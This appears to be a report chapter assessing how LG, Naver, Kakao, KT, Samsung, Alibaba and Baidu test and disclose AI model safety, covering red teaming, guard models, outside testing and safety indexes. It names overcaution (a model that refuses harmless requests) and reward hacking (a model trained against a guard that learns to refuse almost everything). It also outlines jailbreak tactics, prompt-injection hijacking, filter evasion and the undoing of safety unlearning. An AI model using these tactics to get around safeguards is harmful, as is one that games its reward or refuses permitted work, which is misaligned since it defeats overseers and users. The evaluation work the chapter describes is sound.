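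A developer at another company would look for warnings about Naver's SEED models in their model cards. The cards should cover the models without the filters that Naver adds to its own products.

Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base needs a different kind of model card from a finished chatbot. It has had no safety training, so a low refusal rate would be expected and would reveal little about how dangerous the model is. A test of the model's knowledge would be far more useful, and it should be easier to run because testers would not first have to overcome refusals.

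### What open weights change

If users find a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or block those users, but it cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. According to LG AI Research, people had downloaded its EXAONE models more than 8.8 million times by December 2025.

LG has also given up some of its legal control. The licence for the first K-EXAONE banned illegal and harmful uses, and it allowed LG to end the licence and require the user to destroy every copy. K-EXAONE 2.0 is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such ban, although LG still tells users in the model card not to engage in malicious activities. The old licence gave LG grounds to act against a company that sold a harmful version, though it would not have discouraged a determined criminal.

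A model's size offers some protection against misuse, because larger models need more hardware to run. LG AI Research's instructions for running K-EXAONE 2.0 specify 16 high-end Nvidia processors, far more than most hobbyists own. But a well-funded group could rent them, and smaller open models need much less equipment.

Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested the effect of further training a model on harmless material. On 200 unsafe prompts, a guard model flagged 6 percent of the model's Korean answers as unsafe before the extra training and about 16.5 percent after it. In English, the figure rose from 1 percent to about 2.8 percent, which could be chance.

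The evidence for this is uncertain, but it would be worrying for Korean companies whose customers adapt open models. In a related experiment, the guard model also flagged more Korean answers to harmless prompts, which suggests some of its warnings were false. Four people then read the answers, and only two detected a rise in unsafe ones. A developer who releases a Korean model should still repeat its safety tests after ordinary further training, and have Korean speakers check a sample of the results.

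*Safin-1.5* (2026) describes an experiment in which a standard method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model did not last. Lasting removal would seem to be a better solution, since it would leave nothing for an attacker to unlock. Researchers used the method to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology and hacking, then trained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary material, and the effect almost entirely disappeared. This was a very small amount of training, since LG used 44,000 times as much text to pre-train K-EXAONE.

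The same researchers were promoting their own method, which did keep the scores low. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are a crude guide to how much practical help a model can give. Alibaba took a different approach with Qwen4-Max, removing data before the model could learn from it. That may last longer, but a user could still supply the missing material later. A developer can only find out whether either approach lasts by retraining a copy of the model and testing it again.

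For an open-weight model, a good test before release would start with a version that no longer refuses requests. Testers would train it further on the dangerous subject, give it suitable tools, and compare it with the best model that people can already download. If the test version gave much more help than that model, the company could keep the weights closed or limit them to approved users. The testing has to come before release because a company that publishes weights can't first learn from a small group of customers, as it can with a closed model.

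LG could argue that K-EXAONE 2.0 adds little danger because stronger open models already exist. The model's card partly supports this, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher on every ability test except one on finding information in long texts. The argument is reasonable for a model that trails its rivals, but general scores cannot show whether K-EXAONE 2.0 also trails them in biology or hacking. The argument would not hold for the frontier-level EXAONE that LG hopes to finish by January 2027.

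## Red teaming and guard models

Tests such as LG's KGC-SAFETY check how a model answers questions that its developer wrote in advance. A red team can change its approach whenever the model refuses, so it may find faults that a fixed list of questions would miss. The developer can then retrain the model, or add a guard model to block the bad answers that remain.

### What a red-team report should contain

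A company that has "red-teamed" a model may have hired specialists for a month or asked two employees to spend an afternoon on it. Readers need to know who the attackers were, how long they had and what access they were given, because a chatbot behind a filter is harder to attack than the bare model. The red-teaming report should also list the harms the attackers tried to cause, how often they succeeded and what the developer fixed.

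Developers need to test fixes on new requests, because results on the requests used in training can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 60 of 500 disguised requests for help with fraud succeed, a rate of 12 percent. The developer trains the model on those requests, and afterwards only 10 of the 500 succeed, or 2 percent. If 40 of 500 new requests succeed, 8 percent is a better estimate of the model's failure rate.

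The South Korean telecoms company KT describes its red teaming in its *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025). The company used 38 tactics to create roughly 30,000 attack prompts, 95 percent of them in Korean, and measured how often each model gave a harmful answer. In a separate test, it checked whether the models also refused harmless requests.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests not refused |
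|---|---|---|
| KT Mi:dm 2.0 | 36.7% | 86.9% |
| LG EXAONE 3.5, 32 billion parameters | 40.2% | 100% |
| LG EXAONE 3.5, 7.8 billion parameters | 49.2% | 100% |
| Meta Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 41.8% | 100% |

KT's model resisted attacks best, but it was the only one that refused harmless requests, so part of its lead may come from excessive caution. KT, which competes with LG, also wrote the attacks.

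Anthropic released about 40,000 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) so that others could repeat and improve on the work. A company could keep its most effective attacks secret and still publish success rates for each kind of harm.

### Samsung's four phases

Samsung divides its safety evaluation and red teaming into four phases. In planning, staff meet the developers of the model and the surrounding system to identify likely threats, set goals and decide what resources the tests need. In analysis and design, they choose benchmarks and comparison models, study the system's security requirements and design the attacks.

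During evaluation and testing, the red team works in an isolated environment so that its attacks can't disrupt a live product. It uses manual and automated tests, and sends interim reports to the developers for feedback. In operation and maintenance, the evaluators write a final report and plan a second assessment, and the developers choose a remedy before that assessment takes place.

If testers found that a phone assistant revealed private messages in 30 of 400 attempts, the developers might retrain it under Samsung's process, and the evaluators would then check whether the leak had stopped. This second check is a strength because a fix that seems convincing may not work. The interim reports are also useful because they let developers point out badly designed tests. However, developers could also press for easier tests, and Samsung does not explain who decides if they and the evaluators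 disagree.

The framework contains no results, so outsiders cannot tell from it how many attacks succeeded or whether a remedy worked.

### Naver's red team and the 2024 public challenge

Naver has run a red team since the first half of 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. The team combines a subject, such as illegal activity, with a tactic, such as role play or a false premise. Naver then uses the model's answers and the team's ratings in further training. In August 2024, Naver (2024) described regular tests in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, factual errors and copyright infringement.

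The newspaper also reported that HyperCLOVA X had the highest safety score of the models compared, 67.32. That is not a red-team result. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) calculates it from two standard tests:

69.52 × (1 − 0.0317) ≈ 67.32

The first number is the model's score on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The second measures how toxic its completions of passages about social groups were. Neither test involves an attacker who keeps trying after a refusal, so a model could do well on both and still comply with a harmful request after repeated attempts.

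On 11 April 2024, members of the public attacked four Korean models, from Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru, at an event hosted by the science ministry. Naver's *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge 2024* (2024) lists seven harm areas: human rights violations, disinformation, inconsistency, cyberattacks, bias and discrimination, illegal content, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). Naver counted more than a thousand participants, while Asia Business Daily reported about 700. Naver's figure may include people who came for the conference the next day.

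The participants held about 20,000 conversations with the models. According to Naver, 42 percent of attacks "triggered the LLMs to produce wrong information". This is probably the share of attacks that concerned false information rather than the share that succeeded, because Naver gives the figure in answer to a question about where participants concentrated their attacks, and then names bias as the second most frequent type. Naver published no results for individual models, so the event shows little about whether HyperCLOVA X was safer than the others.

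A comparable American event took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, where participants attacked eight models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes the transparency report that followed.

Naver researchers also belonged to the Korean team that came third in a red-teaming contest among nine Asian countries, according to Seoul National University's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024). The newest figure for Naver's own testing is 10,000 checks, which the Korean press reported in September 2026, but this figure is of little use without the number that failed.

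### What the other four companies disclose

LG AI Research uses both its own staff and outside specialists to attack EXAONE. They worked in Korean, English, Spanish, German, Japanese and Vietnamese. They used realistic methods, including adopting a persona, hiding a harmful aim in an innocent setting, approaching it gradually over a long conversation, and using unusual characters to evade filters. The attacks uncovered kinds of risk that LG then added to its taxonomy.

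In this account, LG does not name the outside specialists or report how long they had or how often they succeeded. It was more open about an earlier model, EXAONE 3.5. *Inclusive AI*, a February 2025 post by LG AI Research, presents red-team results for that model, which the institute tested with internal and external datasets.

LG also applied red-team methods to ChatEXAONE, its assistant for office workers, and found a risk in the follow-up questions it suggests. If an employee asked how to get into a colleague's account, the assistant might refuse but then suggest a more effective question. A test of answers alone could miss this. According to LG AI Research's *Red Team Research Trends and Applications for Generative AI*, LG trained the suggestion model to handle malicious requests and added a filter that blocks harmful content in real time.

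Kakao (2026) announced in June that it would offer its red-teaming system to customers of KT Cloud, but gave no results from using the system on its own Kanana models. In August, it published scores from its safety evaluation platform, which tested two small Kanana-2 models on 9,560 items in 35 risk categories. Both scored 0.70, ahead of similar-sized models from Google (0.68 and 0.66) and Alibaba (0.58 and 0.62), according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*.

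Kakao released those two models on 28 July and announced the scores on 18 August, so developers who downloaded the models in the first three weeks did not have the results. Its safety lead, Kim Kyunghoon, described the evaluation as a check in advance, so Kakao may have finished the tests before the release. Kakao plans to run such tests routinely before future releases. The scores would be more useful if Kakao published them on release day.

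Alibaba has published a detailed report on its guard model, but it is unclear whether it red-teams its flagship Qwen models, or with what results. It is also unclear whether Baidu red-teams ERNIE, or with what results. Both companies pledged in 2024 to test their models, and both must test chatbots before filing with the Chinese regulator, but neither the pledge nor the filing rule requires them to publish how many attacks succeeded.

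### How a guard model works

Kakao's guard models check both users' messages and the main model's answers, because either check alone can miss harmful content. For example, a user might ask for a dangerous recipe but replace the revealing words with harmless ones. A guard model that checked both the request and the answer would be more likely to catch the substitution than one that checked only the answer.

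In May 2025, Kakao released three guard models under a licence that allows commercial use (Kakao, 2025). Kanana Safeguard checks users' messages and the AI's answers for harmful content. Safeguard-Siren checks users' messages for legal and policy problems, such as requests for medical advice or personal data. Safeguard-Prompt checks for attempts to manipulate the AI. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard handles most of these tasks in one family of models (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

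| | Kanana Safeguard series | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 billion or 2.1 billion parameters | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters |
| Verdicts | Safe, or unsafe with a category | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category |
| Harmful content | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation | Violence, other illegal acts, sexual content, personal data, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods, copyright |
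| Languages | Mainly Korean; the attack filter also handles English | 119 languages and dialects |
| Training data | Mostly Kakao's own Korean examples | 1.19 million samples: 27% Chinese, 22% English, 10% Korean |

Neither Alibaba's list nor Kakao's has a separate category for weapons of mass destruction. Alibaba's "violence" category includes making weapons, and Kakao's "crime" category could cover it. But if a guard model reports only "crime", the company can't quickly tell a question about shoplifting from one about nerve gas.

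Kakao spent more than 90 percent of Safeguard-Prompt's development time on data. It could find no suitable Korean examples, so it asked a language model to translate foreign attack prompts, but the prompts also worked on that model, which stopped translating properly. Kakao then used conventional translation software, which sometimes changed a prompt so much that it was no longer an attack. The company writes in *AI's self-protection system* that it had to retranslate or delete many of those examples.

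Alibaba's team used several Qwen models to label most of the training data for its guard model and combined their votes. On a small sample, the labels matched human judgements with a score above 0.9 out of 1. But the models could make the same mistakes, which voting would not correct and the guard model would then learn.

The team trained some versions of the guard to be tolerant and others to be cautious, and labeled examples "controversial" when the versions disagreed. A company that uses Qwen3Guard can then choose a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard, is more flexible because it classifies content against a policy the user supplies, according to the company's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*.

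### How accurate the guards are

Developers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the guard's warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of harmful items it catches. The score is high only when both are high, and a perfect score is 100 percent.

Kanana Safeguard's score depends heavily on who tested it. Marker, a Korean company with a competing guard model, published its test results in MarkrAI's *ksafeguard-8b*. Kakao's own figure comes from Featherless AI's *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a summary on a site that hosts the model.

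| Tester | Test | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao | Internal Korean test | 94.6% |
| KT | KT's own Korean test | 93.5% |
| KT | Public Korean ethics questions | 80.2% |
| Marker | Translated harmful and harmless requests | 80.4% |
| Marker | Translated disguised requests | 76.6% |
| Marker | Korean test of false alarms | 74.5% |

Kakao, KT and Marker each found that their own guard model did best. All three results may be honest, since a guard naturally does well on a test that uses the same definitions of harm as its training data. A buyer should therefore give more weight to results from public data or, better still, test the guard on conversations from the buyer's own service.

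Guard models trained on translated English data often block harmless Korean phrases such as *mayak gimbap* (literally "drug gimbap"), a popular snack that people find addictive, and "murderous smile", which means a charming one. In a test built around this problem, Marker's guard wrongly flagged 12.4 percent of the harmless prompts, and the next best guard flagged 31.4 percent. Kanana Safeguard was also in the comparison, so its rate was presumably at least 31.4 percent. All the rates should be lower in ordinary conversation, where such phrases are rarer.

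Qwen3Guard's accuracy also varies by language. These are the F1 scores that Alibaba's team reported for the largest version.

| Language | User messages, strict | User messages, loose | Model answers, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1% | 74.8% | 78.4% |
| Chinese | 90.6% | 62.4% | 76.6% |
| Japanese | 91.3% | 53.9% | 76.9% |
| Arabic | 88.4% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Korean | 86.2% | 54.9% | 77.8% |
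| Indonesian | 75.3% | 54.9% | Not reported |

Scores depended more on the mode than on the language. Strict mode did much better in every language on this test of user messages. On a different English test with a more permissive definition of harm, loose mode scored 82.8 and strict mode 68.9. The guard was the same, so much of the difference comes from people disagreeing about what counts as harmful.

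Other researchers already rely on Qwen3Guard's judgements. *SalamahBench* (2026), which evaluates the safety of Arabic models, uses the largest version, so the guard's mistakes in Arabic could affect other companies' scores.

Qwen3Guard is weak at recognising copyright violations because its training data contained few examples of them. According to Featherless AI, Kanana Safeguard does not take account of earlier turns in a conversation. This is a serious limitation against the gradual attacks that LG's red team used. Kakao itself warns that a "safe" verdict means only that the guard found none of the harms on its list.

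Guard models can also make more errors when they judge an answer before it is finished. Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so a guard that waits for the end may be too late. When KT made Kanana Safeguard judge unfinished answers to the public ethics questions, its score fell from 80.2 to 73.9. Alibaba built a version of Qwen3Guard that checks each new token (a word or part of a word) as it is written. In about 86 percent of test answers, it first flagged a problem in the same sentence that human reviewers had marked. It did less well on a model's written reasoning, where it caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about two-thirds of cases.

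### False alarms and misses

Suppose a messaging app's assistant receives 100,000 messages in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. In strict mode, its guard model catches 95 percent of the harmful messages but wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. In loose mode, it catches 80 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 200 |
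| Harmless messages blocked | 4,950 | 495 |
| Warnings that are correct | 16% | 62% |
| F1 on the day's messages | 28% | 70% |
| F1 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages | 95% | 89% |

The strict guard scores higher on the balanced test but does much worse in the app, where its 5 percent error rate means it wrongly flags 4,950 of 99,000 harmless messages. KT's two tests of Kanana Safeguard had equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, so even a score of 93.5 does not show how many false alarms KakaoTalk's users would face.

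Like LG's safety score, F1 counts every miss equally, so it does not show whether the 150 extra messages that loose mode lets through are mild insults or requests for help with a pathogen. A sensible company would use a strict setting for the most serious harms and a looser one for rudeness. That would be hard with Kanana Safeguard because it gives a verdict without a probability, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Kanana Safeguard*, so the company would have no score to adjust.

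Kakao accepted more missed attacks when it launched Safeguard-Prompt. It judged that blocking ordinary users was the greater risk, partly because another guard would check the main model's answers. If the first guard misses 20 percent of attacks and the second misses 10 percent of those, 2 percent get through. In practice the figure would probably be higher, because a disguised attack that gets past one guard may well get past the other.

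In an experiment that ignored false alarms, Alibaba's team trained a small Qwen model with rewards that depended only on whether Qwen3Guard classified its output as safe. The share of answers that one outside guard model rated safe rose from 64.7 to 100 percent. But the refusal rate also rose, from 12.9 to 96.6 percent, because refusing almost everything was the easiest way to earn the reward.

The team then rewarded helpfulness as well and penalised refusals. The refusal rate fell to 5.3 percent, and the same guard still rated 98.1 percent of answers safe. A larger Qwen model rated only 86.5 percent of the same answers safe. A company that published only the guard's figure would make its model look much safer than it did under the larger model's ratings.

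### Outside testers at the US labs

Anthropic and OpenAI also let outsiders test some models before release. In late 2024, the British and American governments' AI institutes, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. More recently, the British institute tested Claude Opus 4.7, and Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra.

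In 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic published that advice in the system card and said that it had largely fixed the problem in the final model. By contrast, LG's account of its outside specialists leaves out their names, what they found and how the company responded.

Critics point out that the developer still controls much of this testing. It usually chooses the testers, the model version they receive and their deadline, and it pays for some of the testing. A testing firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its conclusions. Government institutes do not depend on such fees, but they need the developer's cooperation to access an unreleased model.

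Time is often the main limit on outside testing. METR said it tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time in 2025. Outside testing cannot prevent harm from internal use if staff are already using the model widely, as they were with GPT-5.5. A developer can also control what the public learns about a test. Google, for example, refused for months to say whether a government had tested Gemini 2.5.

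Developers can fairly reply that only they can provide an unreleased model, and that skilled testers need to be paid. Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts, but laws and professional rules govern those auditors, while an AI developer and its tester mostly settle the terms between themselves. Disclosing who paid, what access the testers had and whether the developer could edit their report would help readers judge the result.

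Naver and Samsung could arrange a similar test with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which helped build ROK-FORTRESS and so already has suitable questions in Korean. The 2024 public challenge used models that had already been released. If the institute tested the next HyperCLOVA X or Gauss model before release, the company would have time to fix the problems the red team found.

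## Outside tests and public scorecards

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The newspaper reported in August that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for inspecting unreleased models. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government's testing centre, CAISI, examine models before release. Most outside tests of the Asian groups' models take place after release.

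### What the Korean institute has published

The institute has published results for only one of the 42 models, Kakao's Kanana. In December 2025, the science ministry announced that Kanana Essence 1.5 had scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety tests, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, and outscoring them is much easier than matching the safest models available in late 2025.

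The unpublished results might be more useful. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists models that could support work on chemical or biological weapons, or get around human oversight, among the risks that need national attention. The institute also evaluates models' offensive hacking skills, according to Money Today. If K-EXAONE is one of the 42, Korean officials may know how well it can attack a network, but developers who download it have only LG's model card, which includes no hacking test.

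The ministry replies that governments very rarely publish such results. It counted two British publications, both joint projects with the United States, and none from Japan, Singapore or the European Union. That count looks low, because the British institute also published results on Chinese models in July 2026.

### How American and British testers examine Chinese models

CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, has published assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. NIST lists no assessment of a model from Alibaba or Baidu. CAISI did test one of Alibaba's open Qwen models alongside Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but only to compare how heavily the models censored their answers.

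CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the kind of outside test that Alibaba's customers are missing. CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. The model refused most of the 30 hacking requests that had a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then set it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and it never refused.

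The two results are consistent because the model had learned to recognise malicious questions but treated an attack as an ordinary programming job when nobody mentioned a victim. A test made up only of questions, like LG's, would miss this failure.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, but less often than other Chinese ones. It did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. CAISI planted 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked.

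UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, its next model. The weights were not yet public, and Moonshot's deadline for releasing them was four days away. The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

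Alibaba and LG could give outsiders a similar period to test a model between its launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot's week was short, but the company could still have kept the weights private if the results had been worse. Such testing is increasingly needed because open models are now close behind closed ones in hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

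### What outsiders found in Qwen

The Chinese state research institute CAICT published safety ratings of 15 models in July 2025. Nine were Qwen models from Alibaba, four came from Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk and three low-risk, and placed one in a "controllable" category. It did not name the models behind most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

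At least five Qwen models must have been rated medium- or high-risk, because 11 of the 15 models were and only six of the 15 came from other companies. A customer can't tell which ones, or whether Alibaba has fixed them. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers tripled under attack, but did not name that model either.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, monitors models from 15 developers and gives each model a risk index for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the year to the third quarter of 2025, reports that Qwen's risk in the first three areas spiked early and then declined. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk in all four areas. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe, so their overall risk was often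 higher.

More recent headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* are less reassuring. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the field but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia had launched a new version of its platform in July, so a change in method may explain part of the rise.

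The most direct comparison of Qwen with American models comes from benchmark scores that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026. HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of harms such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses when it should, using 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories based on laws and company policies. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes a third set, with six tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure and answering hazardous virology questions.

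Alibaba's model has no result for one of the six CAIS tests, so the last column is a new average of the five tests that all eight models took.

| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | CAIS, published average (lower is better) | CAIS, five shared tests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 | 42.4 |
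| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 | 54.1 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 | 64.9 |

Qwen has the best HELM score of the eight. It scored 0.97 on the part that also penalises needless refusals, so it did not get its overall score by refusing everything. GLM 5.1 scored only 0.46 on that part, so its excellent AIR-Bench result may be partly due to excessive caution.

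The CAIS results are much worse for Alibaba. The average CAIS published ranks Qwen fifth of the eight models, but Qwen has no score for the test on attacks against AI agents, where most of the other models did badly. On the five shared tests, Qwen ranks seventh, ahead of only Mistral.

The virology result is the most worrying of the five. Lower scores are better in every CAIS test, so Qwen's 99.5 must mean that it refused almost none of the hazardous expert-level questions. Gemini also scored 99.5, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. A model can apparently recognise a crude request for a bomb but miss a dangerous question that sounds like normal laboratory work. The score is evidence of weak safeguards but not of dangerous skill, because the test doesn't show whether Qwen's answers were correct.

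Small differences in the table mean little, and Google's figures have problems. Its HELM average of 0.87 leaves out a score of zero on a multiple-choice test of social bias. Including that score would lower the average to 0.70, although the test probably malfunctioned, since random guessing would score above zero. Google's AIR-Bench average is lower than all four of the scores it is meant to summarise, which is impossible for an average.

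### Tests of EXAONE and HyperCLOVA X

Independent evidence on the Korean models is thinner. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including LG's EXAONE, Naver's HyperCLOVA X and Alibaba's Qwen2. "Sovereign" models are those that companies build largely for their own country's language and culture. The researchers wrote or collected 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions for each of six languages, drawing on sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, and ran every model five times.

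HyperCLOVA X answered 71.7 percent of the Korean questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 87.6 percent. The questions test cultural knowledge, such as which festivals people celebrated in the Joseon era, and not safety. They are still relevant because Korean companies often argue that a home-grown model will handle local sensitivities better, and a model that knows less about the country starts with a disadvantage. The larger version of Qwen2 beat every other model on the Chinese questions, which supports the argument in China's case.

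The team also tried to jailbreak the models, and concluded that the development of sovereign models "has often missed out on even the most basic safety standards". This is a serious criticism of the group as a whole, but it doesn't show how EXAONE or HyperCLOVA X would perform today, because their developers have since released newer models. Chae and colleagues pointed out that safety measures described in one technical report may not carry over to later versions, so developers have to repeat the tests for each version.

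A newer benchmark tests models that read both text and images. KT and Korea University built it with 14,135 samples and tested 12 models on it, including one from Naver, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. Half of the benchmark adapts universal risks to Korean life, and the rest covers problems specific to Korea, such as fraud against tenants and the territorial dispute over the Dokdo islands.

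*KSAFE-MM* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, reports detailed attack results for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Google's Gemma. Most models resisted attacks that used a standard template, but they failed much more often when the attacker presented a harmful request as a program to run or a scene to simulate. Guard models also missed some of the attacks. KT sells models that compete with Naver's, which makes the test less independent than one from a university alone.

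### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 is broader than any of these tests because it grades companies, not just models. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

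Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator in a domain should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades equally to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. A company needs at least 0.7 for a D-, and anything lower is an F.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
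|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
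| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI gets a C on the scorecard but a C+ in one passage of the Index. The C fits the scale better because OpenAI's score is just under the 2.3 required for a C+. Alibaba's overall grade is unchanged from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition.

Alibaba's best grade is for current harms, where Qwen's benchmark scores helped but other indicators were less favourable. The Future of Life Institute found that users cannot opt out of having their conversations, with identifying details removed, used to train Alibaba's models. Anthropic also trains on consumers' conversations by default, but lets them opt out. Alibaba's open-weight models have no safeguards designed to survive retraining.

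Alibaba got an F for risk assessment because it has not published tests for dangerous capabilities and there are gaps in its outside testing. Its D- for safety frameworks is generous, since it has no such framework, but the reviewers gave it some credit for signing relevant commitments and having dedicated safety teams.

### How much weight the grade can bear

The institute relies mainly on public documents and assumes that what companies write in them is true. Alibaba did not answer the 35-question survey that could have filled some of the gaps, so its F for risk assessment may reflect poor disclosure more than poor practice.

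Disclosure alone could change a company's grade. Suppose Alibaba had already run thorough tests for dangerous capabilities, and publishing them raised its risk assessment score from zero to 2.3, a C+. Risk assessment makes up a sixth of the overall score, which would rise by about 0.38, from 0.87 to 1.25. Alibaba would move from a D- to a D, though its models would be no safer. Customers would still benefit because they could check the tests.

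A company can answer the survey and still get a poor grade. Z.ai answered it and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba. Seven reviewers with different priorities award the grades, so a gap that small is not meaningful. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed that Alibaba deserved a D- or were split between a C and an F.

Weighting the domains equally also affects the result. A company buying a customer-service chatbot may care a lot about current harms and very little about a supplier's plan for superhuman AI. Alibaba's C- is more useful to that buyer than its D-, and makes Alibaba look better than Meta. A government deciding whether a model could help terrorists would care more about the F.

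Other ratings add little about the six groups. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates published safety frameworks, and Alibaba has not published one. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its own frameworks domain, so its scores there are not independent of SaferAI's. The two editions of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index that the institute cites, from October 2023 and May 2024, are too old to help assess current models. Naver's 2024 framework was presumably among the twelve that a study graded in December 2025, but Naver has since published ASF 2.0.

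### Is the gap regional?

The five American companies in the Index average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones average 0.74, a gap of about 1.04. Most of that gap comes from the higher scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, about 0.25 above the Chinese average.

The failing grades went to one company from each region, xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". California's transparency law applies to xAI as well as to Anthropic, so being subject to American law is not enough to earn a company a good grade.

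A division between three leading labs and everyone else fits the overall scores better than a division by region. The largest gap between neighbours in the ranking, 0.69, separates Google DeepMind from Meta. Region still matters to some extent, because all three leaders are American or belong to an American group, and no Chinese company scores above 0.88. Nine companies are too few to fully separate the effect of a company's country from that of its age, money and early interest in safety.

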